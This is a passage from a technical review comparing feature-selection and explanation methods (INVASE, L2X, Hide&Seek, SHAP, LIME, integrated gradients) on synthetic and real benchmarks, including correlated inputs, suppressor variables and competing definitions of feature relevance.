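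| INVASE, Yoon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 75 | 87 |
| INVASE, 2026, λ = 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 75 | 85 |
| INVASE, 2026, λ = 1.2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 63 | 84 |
| L2X, Yoon | 6 | 81 | 58 | 51 | 37 | 66 |
| L2X, 2026 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| REAL-X, 2026 | 48 | 72 | 93 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Hide&Seek, 2026 | 90 | 96 | 97 | 66 | 77 | 70 |

With a good λ, INVASE's results reproduce almost exactly across the two groups, but L2X's do not. L2X's score on Syn2 fell from 81 to 10, compared with 4 for random guessing. This again suggests that the 2026 version had too little training.

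Hide&Seek clearly leads on the switching datasets with 11 inputs. With 100 inputs, REAL-X is slightly ahead of it on Syn4, and INVASE is far ahead on Syn6. Because Hide&Seek trains quickly, Ellinson and her co-authors also averaged the masks of ten copies, each trained on a random 90% of the inputs. This raised its scores on the three switching datasets to 73, 79 and 75, but it was still ten points behind INVASE on Syn6.

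INVASE's zero on Syn1 comes from selecting no inputs, the failure that Sun and Wang designed IC-INVASE to avoid. This is especially likely on Syn1 because neither X1 nor X2 reduces the loss on its own, so the penalty can eliminate both before the selector has tried them together. Sun and Wang start with long lists of inputs, which they argue are easier to get right because, if M inputs matter, a correct list of M stays correct when padded with arbitrary inputs to length N > M.

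Passemiers and colleagues used tables with many columns but only 1,000 rows. They left out L2X, INVASE and TabNet but included LassoNet, a neural network that uses an input only if its direct linear link to the output is active. On the ring-shaped rule, where the forest was perfect, LassoNet found 35% of the planted features on average. On XOR, LassoNet found 82% and the forest 55%.

The XOR averages cover 11 table widths, from 2 inputs to 2,048. LassoNet's 82% is 9/11, because it was perfect up to 512 inputs, the ninth width, and found nothing at larger widths. The forest's 55% is 6/11, which fits the same pattern with a limit of 64 inputs. This agrees with the results on Syn1, where a random forest was perfect with 11 inputs and Yoon's extremely randomised trees found about half of the planted features with 100.

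An ordinary neural network has a different problem in wide tables. Passemiers and colleagues trained such a network on 64 inputs of pure noise, and it memorized the labels of all 1,000 training rows. The gradient-based explanation methods they applied to these networks found only about a third of the planted features on the ring, averaged over the same widths.

Among 21 selectors also run on 11 real datasets, the random forest had the best average rank (6.3), followed by LassoNet (7.2). mRMR, which favours inputs related to the label but not to each other, ranked second on the synthetic data but 19th here. These ranks need some caution. Passemiers and colleagues scored each selection by training a random forest on the selected inputs, which may favour the forest's own choices. They also gave the lowest rank to any run that took longer than three days, which happened to mRMR twice. On the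 GISETTE dataset, every method scored 0.994 or 0.995.

### Correlated inputs and real records

To test the methods on correlated inputs, Ellinson and her co-authors redrew the inputs of Syn1 to Syn6 so that every pair had the same correlation ρ, which they varied from 0 to 0.9. Hide&Seek had the highest average F1 at every ρ. The next table shows the percentage of rows in Syn4 to Syn6 for which each method selected X11, from one run per dataset.

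| ρ | Hide&Seek | REAL-X | SHAP | INVASE | L2X | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.8 | 100 | 81 | 55 | 58 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 99.9 | 100 | 82 | 79 | 57 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 97 | 84 | 56 | 88 |

LIME seems to improve dramatically, but the task also becomes easier. In the original Syn4, 50% of labels are 1 when X11 is negative and 56% otherwise. As ρ approaches 1, the inputs become identical, U approaches X² when X11 is negative and 4X² − 4 otherwise, and the shares approach about 33% and 66%. A method can then select X11 because it predicts the label, without detecting that it switches the formula for U.

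Real records have less regular correlations. Ellinson and her co-authors took 30,000 records of credit card clients with 23 columns, kept the inputs, and replaced the real label (whether the client defaulted) with labels generated by the six rules. Monthly bills and payments served as most of X1 to X10, and age served as the switch.

| Labels | Hide&Seek TPR/FDR | Hide&Seek AUC | INVASE TPR/FDR | INVASE AUC | REAL-X TPR/FDR | REAL-X AUC |
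| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syn1 | 100/1 | 0.664 | 100/0 | 0.601 | 100/22 | 0.641 |
| Syn2 | 67/26 | 0.885 | 100/0 | 0.863 | 49/13 | 0.878 |
| Syn3 | 100/0 | 0.767 | 98/0 | 0.752 | 63/11 | 0.729 |
| Syn4 | 87/34 | 0.828 | 58/31 | 0.815 | 63/35 | 0.809 |
| Syn5 | 96/28 | 0.700 | 80/28 | 0.675 | 79/41 | 0.663 |
| Syn6 | 87/39 | 0.867 | 73/31 | 0.858 | 48/38 | 0.845 |
| Real label | unknown | 0.770 | unknown | 0.771 | unknown | 0.756 |

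On Syn1 and Syn2, INVASE selected exactly the relevant features but had the lowest test AUC of the three methods. On Syn1, its AUC was 0.063 below Hide&Seek's, with standard errors of 0.002. Someone choosing a feature selector by AUC would have picked the wrong method on both datasets.

Hide&Seek probably scored 67/26 on Syn2 because similar columns can substitute for one another. If the appendix lists the columns in the order X1 to X11, the four planted features are the bills of four consecutive months. These are highly correlated, so two or three of them nearly determine the sum of the four squares, and leaving one out lowers the penalty. The bills of the months before and after can also stand in for a planted one. It is not clear why INVASE was not affected in the same way.

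Hide&Seek still leads on the switching rules, but its FDR rises from 3–4% with independent inputs to 28–39%. Users with such records can therefore expect about a third of the selected features to be irrelevant, even with the best method in the comparison. Hide&Seek and INVASE predict the real label equally well, so the AUC does not help decide which one to trust.

Ellinson and her co-authors ran a second test on real inputs, using census data on Californian housing with a different rule in each of three bands of longitude. Hide&Seek had an F1 of 88, INVASE and REAL-X 83, SHAP 74, LIME 56 and L2X 52. The methods ranked in roughly the same order on Syn4 to Syn6.

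### Separate controls for dependence and interaction

Real data differ from Syn1 to Syn6 in several ways at once, so these experiments do not show which difference matters. A design by Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, varies two of them separately. It has eight normally distributed inputs, and every pair has correlation ρ. The rule is

f(x) = κ · (√(1 − τ) · A(x) + √τ · H(x))

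where A is a sum of one-input terms, H = x1·x2 + x3·x4 + 0.8·x5·x6, and κ fixes the overall spread. With independent inputs, A and H are uncorrelated, so τ is exactly the share of the variance that comes from interactions.

Selbæk and Hammer grade an explanation by how well it reproduces the model's predictions. They turn it into one curve per input, add up the curves' values for a new row, and compare the sum with the model's output. One method they test is the partial dependence plot (PDP), which sets an input to a given value in every row and averages the model's predictions. They prove that when inputs are independent, the sum of the PDP curves is the best additive summary of the model, because averaging over the other inputs then gives the model's expected prediction given the fixed input.

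SHAP had a lower R² than PDP on all five synthetic designs with independent inputs, by 0.005 on average. On 13 real datasets, it had a higher R² on 12 and led by 0.096 on average. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the reversal to dependence between the inputs. The theory supports them, but real datasets also differ from the synthetic ones in other ways, and the reported comparison is between real data and synthetic data with independent inputs. Their synthetic designs with correlated inputs would allow a cleaner test.

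This score measures how well an explanation conveys the model, so it does not predict TPR or FDR. A model that had learned Syn1 perfectly would have flat PDP curves for X1 and X2, and by the theorem no other additive summary could do better. Feature selection rankings on Syn1 to Syn6 may not hold on real data, because these datasets all have ρ = 0, the only setting where SHAP and PDP ranked in the opposite order from real data.

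### Adding useless columns to real tables

*A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues, 2023) starts from 12 real datasets and adds columns until these make up half or three quarters of the total. The added columns are of three types: random noise, copies of real columns mixed half and half with noise, and products of two real columns. Each selector ranks all columns, and a new network trains on the top k, where k is the original number of columns. The benchmark then ranks the selectors by that network's accuracy or prediction error on test data. The table gives average ranks among nine options, where lower is better, when three quarters of the columns are additions and the final predictor is a standard neural network.

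| Selector | Random noise | Noisy copies | Products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.17 |
| XGBoost | 2.08 | 2.58 | 5.00 |
| Random forest | 2.91 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
| One-input statistical test | 2.50 | 7.50 | 7.25 |
| Lasso | 4.33 | 5.00 | 3.67 |
| No selection | 7.41 | 7.58 | 4.92 |

Cherepanova and her co-authors propose Deep Lasso, which penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to each input. It is the only method near the top for all three types of irrelevant column. When the irrelevant columns are random noise, even a test that looks at one column at a time ranks close to XGBoost, which supports their view that pure noise is too easy. Syn1 to Syn6 use only random noise for their irrelevant columns.

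XGBoost fell on products partly because of one dataset, ALOI, where its accuracy was 0.459 and Deep Lasso's was 0.959. XGBoost was too slow to tune on ALOI, so Cherepanova and colleagues used its default settings.

This approach uses realistic inputs and a score that matters to anyone who selects features for prediction. It also avoids unfairly penalizing selectors for choosing a product of two real columns. Such a product can be more useful than either column, but a benchmark with planted labels would count it as a mistake.

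With real data, the relevant features are not known. On the dataset Jannis with random noise added, every selector's ranking AUC for separating the original columns from noise was between 0.61 and 0.77, although their test accuracies were good and nearly equal. Many of the original columns are probably as useless as the noise, and nobody knows which. Accuracy, like test AUC on Syn3, also barely drops when a method misses a weak but relevant feature. Every selector in this benchmark returns one list per dataset, so the results provide no evidence about instance-wise selection.

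### Which orders survive

INVASE's lead over L2X on switching rules is among the more stable results. It holds in four of five papers with 11 inputs, in two independent experiments with 100 inputs, and on the housing data. In the fifth paper, INVASE performed far below its usual level. L2X's absolute scores vary too much to cite without the training settings.

Tree ensembles beat neural selectors by a large margin, even with thousands of noise columns, when each relevant input has some effect alone. When the rule is a pure product, this advantage disappears once the table has more than about a hundred columns. The lasso will fail on Syn1 and Syn2 in any laboratory, because its failure follows from the symmetry of the rules.

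The order of the best instance-wise methods is much less certain. Hide&Seek leads on most switching tasks, but INVASE beat it on Syn2 with credit records and on Syn6 with 100 inputs, and which of the two leads, and by how much, depends on λ. These changes are larger than the leads of a few points in the standard tables. TabNet's place is unknown because the experiments with correlated inputs, credit records or added columns don't include it.

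## What "relevant" means: the rule behind the data or the model's behaviour

TPR and FDR compare a selection with the inputs that generated the labels. Many people who use SHAP or LIME instead want to know which inputs a particular trained model relies on. The two sets of inputs match if the model has learned the rule behind the data. If it has not, an explanation can describe the model correctly and still score poorly.

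### A correct explanation of a flawed model

The L2X experiments mix the two meanings of "relevant". Chen and colleagues define the target of L2X as the response of a trained network, so Y in their formulas follows the network's predicted probabilities, not the labels in the data. They then scored the selections against the planted features, assuming the network had learned them. They based this assumption on the network's error rate, which they did not report.

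A network's error rate can hide both relevant inputs that it ignores and irrelevant inputs that it uses. For example, a network can ignore X8 in Syn3 with almost no loss of AUC, and a faithful explanation of that network would leave out X8 and get a TPR of 75%. If a network trained on Syn1 has learned X1·X2 plus a chance pattern in X7·X8, a faithful explanation includes all four inputs and gets an FDR of 50%. A method that selected only X1 and X2 would score perfectly but misdescribe the network. Yoon's overfitted network with 100 inputs had probably learned chance patterns like this on Syn1.

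A low score can therefore come from the model or from the feature selector. SHAP's weak result on Syn1 in the 2026 rerun could mean that XGBoost failed to learn the product or that SHAP misidentified the features XGBoost used. The result improved with more training rows, which suggests that XGBoost had not learned the product.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) describe an image experiment with the same ambiguity in *XAI-Units*, a benchmark for explanation methods. They trained classifiers to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds and measured how much of each explanation fell inside the shape. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, DeepLIFT put 94% of the importance inside the shape for a convolutional network. When some shapes appeared more often on certain backgrounds, the share fell to 52%. The second network was no less accurate (93% against 86%, with large differences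 between runs). It had probably learned to use the background, so DeepLIFT scored lower for correctly showing what the network used.

### An input the best model needs although the label ignores it

Even a perfect model can use inputs that have nothing to do with the label. Take

x1 = z + d, x2 = d, y = z

where z is −1 or 1 with equal probability and d is independent noise with a standard normal distribution. The sign of x1 predicts y correctly 84% of the time. The second input is pure noise and predicts nothing. But x1 − x2 = z, so a linear model with weights 1 and −1 is always right. An input like x2, which carries no information about the label but cleans up another input, is called a suppressor variable.

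*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. The disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees that the model uses sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

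The size of a feature's weight doesn't show whether the feature is a suppressor. If x2 recorded 0.2·d instead of d, the best weights would be 1 and −5, and ranking by absolute weight would put the suppressor first.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived what common methods report for a general version of this problem, in which the noise in the two inputs can have any correlation. In the simple example above, their formulas give these scores:

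| Method | x1 | x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient (the model's weight) | 1 | −1 |
| Slope of the partial dependence plot | 1 | −1 |
| Rise in squared error when the input is removed | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in squared error when the input is shuffled | 4 | 2 |
| Pattern (covariance with the model's output) | 1 | 0 |

Only the pattern method gives x2 a score of zero, because the model's output is z and d is independent of z. The 2021 experiments had a similar result for trained models. Each synthetic image was the sum of a pattern that depended on the class, a distractor pattern that did not, and noise. On linear classifiers of these images, most of the methods tested, including LIME and SHAP, failed to distinguish the class pixels from the suppressors.

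Under the formal goal of instance-wise selection, a selector should get credit for choosing x2. The label's probability given x1 alone differs from its probability given both inputs, so the smallest sufficient set is {x1, x2}. Adding x2 also raises the highest achievable test AUC from 0.92 to 1. Wilming and colleagues disagree, arguing that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, which x2 is not.

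Their criterion would reject both planted features in Syn1, X1 and X2, because neither is associated with the label on its own. This problem did not arise in their test data, which were linear and had no interactions.

Syn1 to Syn6 cannot test how selectors treat suppressors, because the program draws each label from the planted inputs themselves. Once those inputs are known, no other input can help predict the label, even in the variants with correlated inputs. Suppressors appear when a table contains only a contaminated measurement of the quantity that matters, as with the blood marker.

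### Five meanings of "irrelevant"

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye define relevance by first saying what it would mean for a feature to have none. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish five notions and sort existing methods by the one they target:

- Marginal: the feature is independent of the label. Correlation and mutual information target this notion, though correlation detects only linear links.
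- Conditional: the feature adds no information once all the other inputs are known. Knockoffs, which compare each input with an artificial imitation, target this notion, and so does the lasso if the label follows a sparse linear rule.
- Risk-based: the best predictor of a chosen type does equally well without the feature. LOCO targets this notion by refitting a model without one input and comparing the losses.
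- Functional: the prediction function does not change with the feature. Saliency maps and integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, target this notion.
- Causal: setting the feature to another value does not change the distribution of the label. Causal Shapley values apply a version of this notion to the model's output.

They could not match the impurity importance of tree ensembles to any single notion of relevance. If two inputs are identical copies, different trees split on different copies, so both get credit even though each is redundant given the other.

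The notions give different answers for the suppressor example and for Syn1:

| Notion | Relevant in the suppressor example | Relevant in Syn1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | x1 | none |
| Conditional | x1, x2 | X1, X2 |
| Risk-based | x1, x2 | X1, X2 (none if the predictor must be linear) |
| Functional, for the best model | x1, x2 | X1, X2 |
| Causal | none | none on average; X1, X2 if the other inputs stay fixed |

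The causal row is empty for the suppressor example because the disease changes the marker, but changing the marker would not change the disease. No row selects x1 alone in the first case and both X1 and X2 in the second, so a researcher who wants to find interactions but ignore suppressors needs more than one notion of relevance.

On Syn1 to Syn6, the conditional and functional notions of relevance both give the planted list of features for the dataset as a whole, as does the risk-based notion with a flexible predictor. Papers that use these datasets can therefore leave their notion unstated without affecting that list. Which features are relevant to a single row is still open to dispute, as with X11.

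Raskutti and his co-authors built ten data designs to separate the notions of relevance. Each design has 18 inputs. Twelve are independent noise, and the other six have a special role. The table describes that role and gives the labels they assigned.

| Design | Features in question | Irrelevant under | Relevant under |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D1 to D3 | terms of a linear, squared or pairwise-product rule | none | all five |
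| D4 | inputs whose signs matter only in pairs | marginal | the other four |
| D5 | correlated stand-ins that the rule ignores | the other four | marginal |
| D6 | noisy readings of hidden causes | causal | the other four |
| D7 | earlier links in a chain that ends in the label | conditional, risk-based, functional | marginal, causal |
| D8 | near-duplicates that the rule averages | conditional, risk-based, causal | marginal, functional |
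| D9 | noisy squares of relevant inputs, with linear predictors | conditional, functional, causal | marginal, risk-based |
| D10 | inputs that change only the spread of the outcome | risk-based, functional | marginal, conditional, causal |

Some of the table's relevance labels do not fit the definitions. Raskutti and his co-authors prove that the marginal and causal notions agree when an input is randomised. The D4 inputs are independent random draws, and changing one does not change the label's overall distribution, so they are irrelevant under the causal definition. They are relevant only if the other inputs stay fixed. D3 with yes-or-no labels has the same kind of rule as Syn1, so its features are marginally irrelevant, although the table lists them as relevant under every notion. None of the ten designs contains a suppressor like x2, the case on which Wilming's group based its argument.

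Methods that explain a function were given the true rule, so a poorly trained model could not affect the result. Each method's score was the share of its total importance that went to features irrelevant under each notion. With 500 rows, correlation credited the stand-ins in D5, and knockoffs mostly did not. On the near-duplicates in D8, integrated gradients credited both members of each pair, and LOCO credited almost nothing because removing one copy barely worsens prediction. SAGE, which averages an input's contribution over many subsets of the others, did worst on the chains in D7. An early link in a chain is useful whenever the later links are missing from the subset, so SAGE credits it even though the last link already contains everything the label depends on.

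Some failures had causes other than a mismatch of notions. LOCO targets the risk-based notion, under which the product terms in D3 are relevant, but it missed them because its fitted models did not learn the interactions. MinShap, a variant that takes an input's smallest contribution over all subsets instead of the average, gave every feature in D3 and D4 a score of zero because each contributes nothing without its partner. MinShap would fail on Syn1 for the same reason.

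The choice between notions of relevance also matters on real data. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to tell two types of tumour apart from 300 molecular measurements on 461 samples. Integrated gradients gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin, which knockoffs did not detect. The lasso and knockoffs gave high importance to a microRNA whose value hardly changes the forest's average prediction. The method would therefore affect which molecule a laboratory picked for a follow-up experiment.

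### Building the truth into the model

A benchmark can avoid having to work out what a trained network has learned by using a network whose workings are known. Lee and colleagues set the weights of small networks by hand and generated data to match. In their simplest test, the network computes a weighted sum, so the correct importance of each input is its weight times its value. Other tests have inputs that cancel each other out or a categorical input that changes another input's weight.

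Most of these tests set inputs to zero one at a time and define the correct importance of each as the resulting drop in output. These values depend on the order of removal. Suppose x adds 2 to the output and c cancels it, so that the output is 0, and c does nothing on its own. The tests remove c first, which raises the output to 2, and then x, which returns it to 0, so the importance is −2 for c and 2 for x. If x were removed first, the output would stay at 0 throughout, and both would have an importance of 0.

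The interaction test removes the inputs in the other order. A yes-or-no input c determines which of two weights applies to x. Once x is zero, c has no effect, so the correct importance of c is exactly zero in every row. Shapley value sampling averages over all orders and gives c some credit, which is probably why it had a mean squared error of 0.073 on the hand-built network, compared with 0.000 for integrated gradients. A benchmark that counted c as relevant, as Syn4 to Syn6 do with their switch feature, could reverse the ranking of the two methods.

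Rankings also changed between hand-built and trained networks. On the cancellation test, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 with the hand-built network and 0.060 with a trained one. Shapley value sampling had errors of 0.055 and 0.068. Lee and colleagues suspect that the hand-built network concentrates the cancellation in a few units whose gradient becomes zero, while a trained network spreads it over many. They acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones. They also have no correct importances for two test types, sudden changes in the gradient and general logical formulas.

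Hand-built networks are better for finding bugs. In one test, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class and so cannot affect the prediction. DeepLIFT should give them no importance, but the version in the software library Captum had an error of 62.9. When Lee and colleagues applied it to the raw class scores and normalised the result, as the original DeepLIFT paper recommends, the error fell to zero.

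*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* keeps the trained model and defines an input's correct importance as the change in the model's output after an intervention on that input. On images of birds, for example, the intervention removes a wing or the beak. Because importance is defined by the model's output, the model's accuracy is not supposed to matter, and one of the test models, a time-series classifier, had an F1 of only 0.63. This approach does not need the assumption behind the L2X experiments.

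The weak point of that study is its choice of intervention. The table has three inputs, each with a value between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, and the intervention lowers one input by a single step. The resulting change in output is almost exactly the gradient times 0.01, so the test favours the plain gradient. The plain gradient had a similarity of 0.980 to the correct importance, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.784 for LORE (a rule-based method), 0.642 for integrated gradients, 0.601 for Kernel SHAP and 0.560 for LIME. Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP measure change from a baseline of zero, so an intervention that set an input to zero would have suited them better.

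A third benchmark, *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), combines the two kinds of truth by scoring explanations of a trained network against the importance of each input in the rule behind the labels. Its three tasks each have 20 inputs, three classes and 5,000 rows. In the linear task, an input's importance is its weight for the class times its distance from the mean, as a share of the total. For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam computed importance by making tiny changes to the inputs of the true rule.

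The method he proposes, AGOP-IxG, multiplies the gradient for a row by a matrix that summarises the gradients over the whole training set. This removes directions in which the network's output rarely varies. The table shows the share of importance that each method gave to irrelevant inputs (lower is better):

| Task | AGOP-IxG | SHAP | Integrated gradients | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
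| Linear | 0.066 | 0.160 | 0.245 | 0.172 |
| Sparse nonlinear | 0.244 | 0.409 | 0.453 | 0.619 |
| Interaction | 0.402 | 0.496 | 0.526 | 0.629 |

Katakam scored only the rows that the network classified correctly, about 840 to 920 of every 1,000 test rows, because a wrong answer may come from the wrong inputs, but a right answer may too. On the nonlinear tasks, his networks fitted every training label, including some set by random noise, so they had probably learned chance patterns in the irrelevant inputs. Some of the importance that SHAP gave to those inputs may therefore have been correct. Averaging over the training set may bring AGOP-IxG closer to the rule and further from the network, which would improve its scores. The results also cover only one type of network and four random seeds. On two real datasets, where Katakam removed the top-ranked inputs and retrained, AGOP-IxG came last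 of five methods on one and third on the other, though the gaps between methods were small.

### Discovery and auditing

For scientific discovery, scoring selectors against the rule behind the data makes sense. A geneticist who trains a model to find genes linked to a cancer cares about the cancer, not the model. If the selected genes include a suppressor, the laboratory could waste months studying it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that methods which credit suppressors cannot answer causal questions, because changing a suppressor can alter the model's output without affecting the real outcome. Selectors such as INVASE and Hide&Seek learn directly from the labels, so the list of planted features is a natural standard for them.

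An auditor needs to know what the model does, including what it does wrongly. In the medical example, the auditor may have to find out whether a diagnostic model uses the patient's sex. The pattern method would give sex an importance of zero, although the model cannot make its predictions without it. Likewise, an auditor would want to see the DeepLIFT explanations that put half of the importance on the background, but a score based on the shape alone would penalize those explanations.

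Scoring against the data requires choosing a definition of relevance, and scoring against the model requires choosing an intervention, a baseline and sometimes an order of removal. On Syn1 to Syn6, an experimenter can compute both scores for the same explanation. Because the inputs are independent, shuffling one never creates an unusual row, so the change in the network's predictions fairly measures how much the network uses that input. If an explanation matches the shuffling results but not the list of planted features, the network has learned the wrong rule. If it matches neither, and shuffling shows that the network relies on the planted features, the explanation method is at fault.
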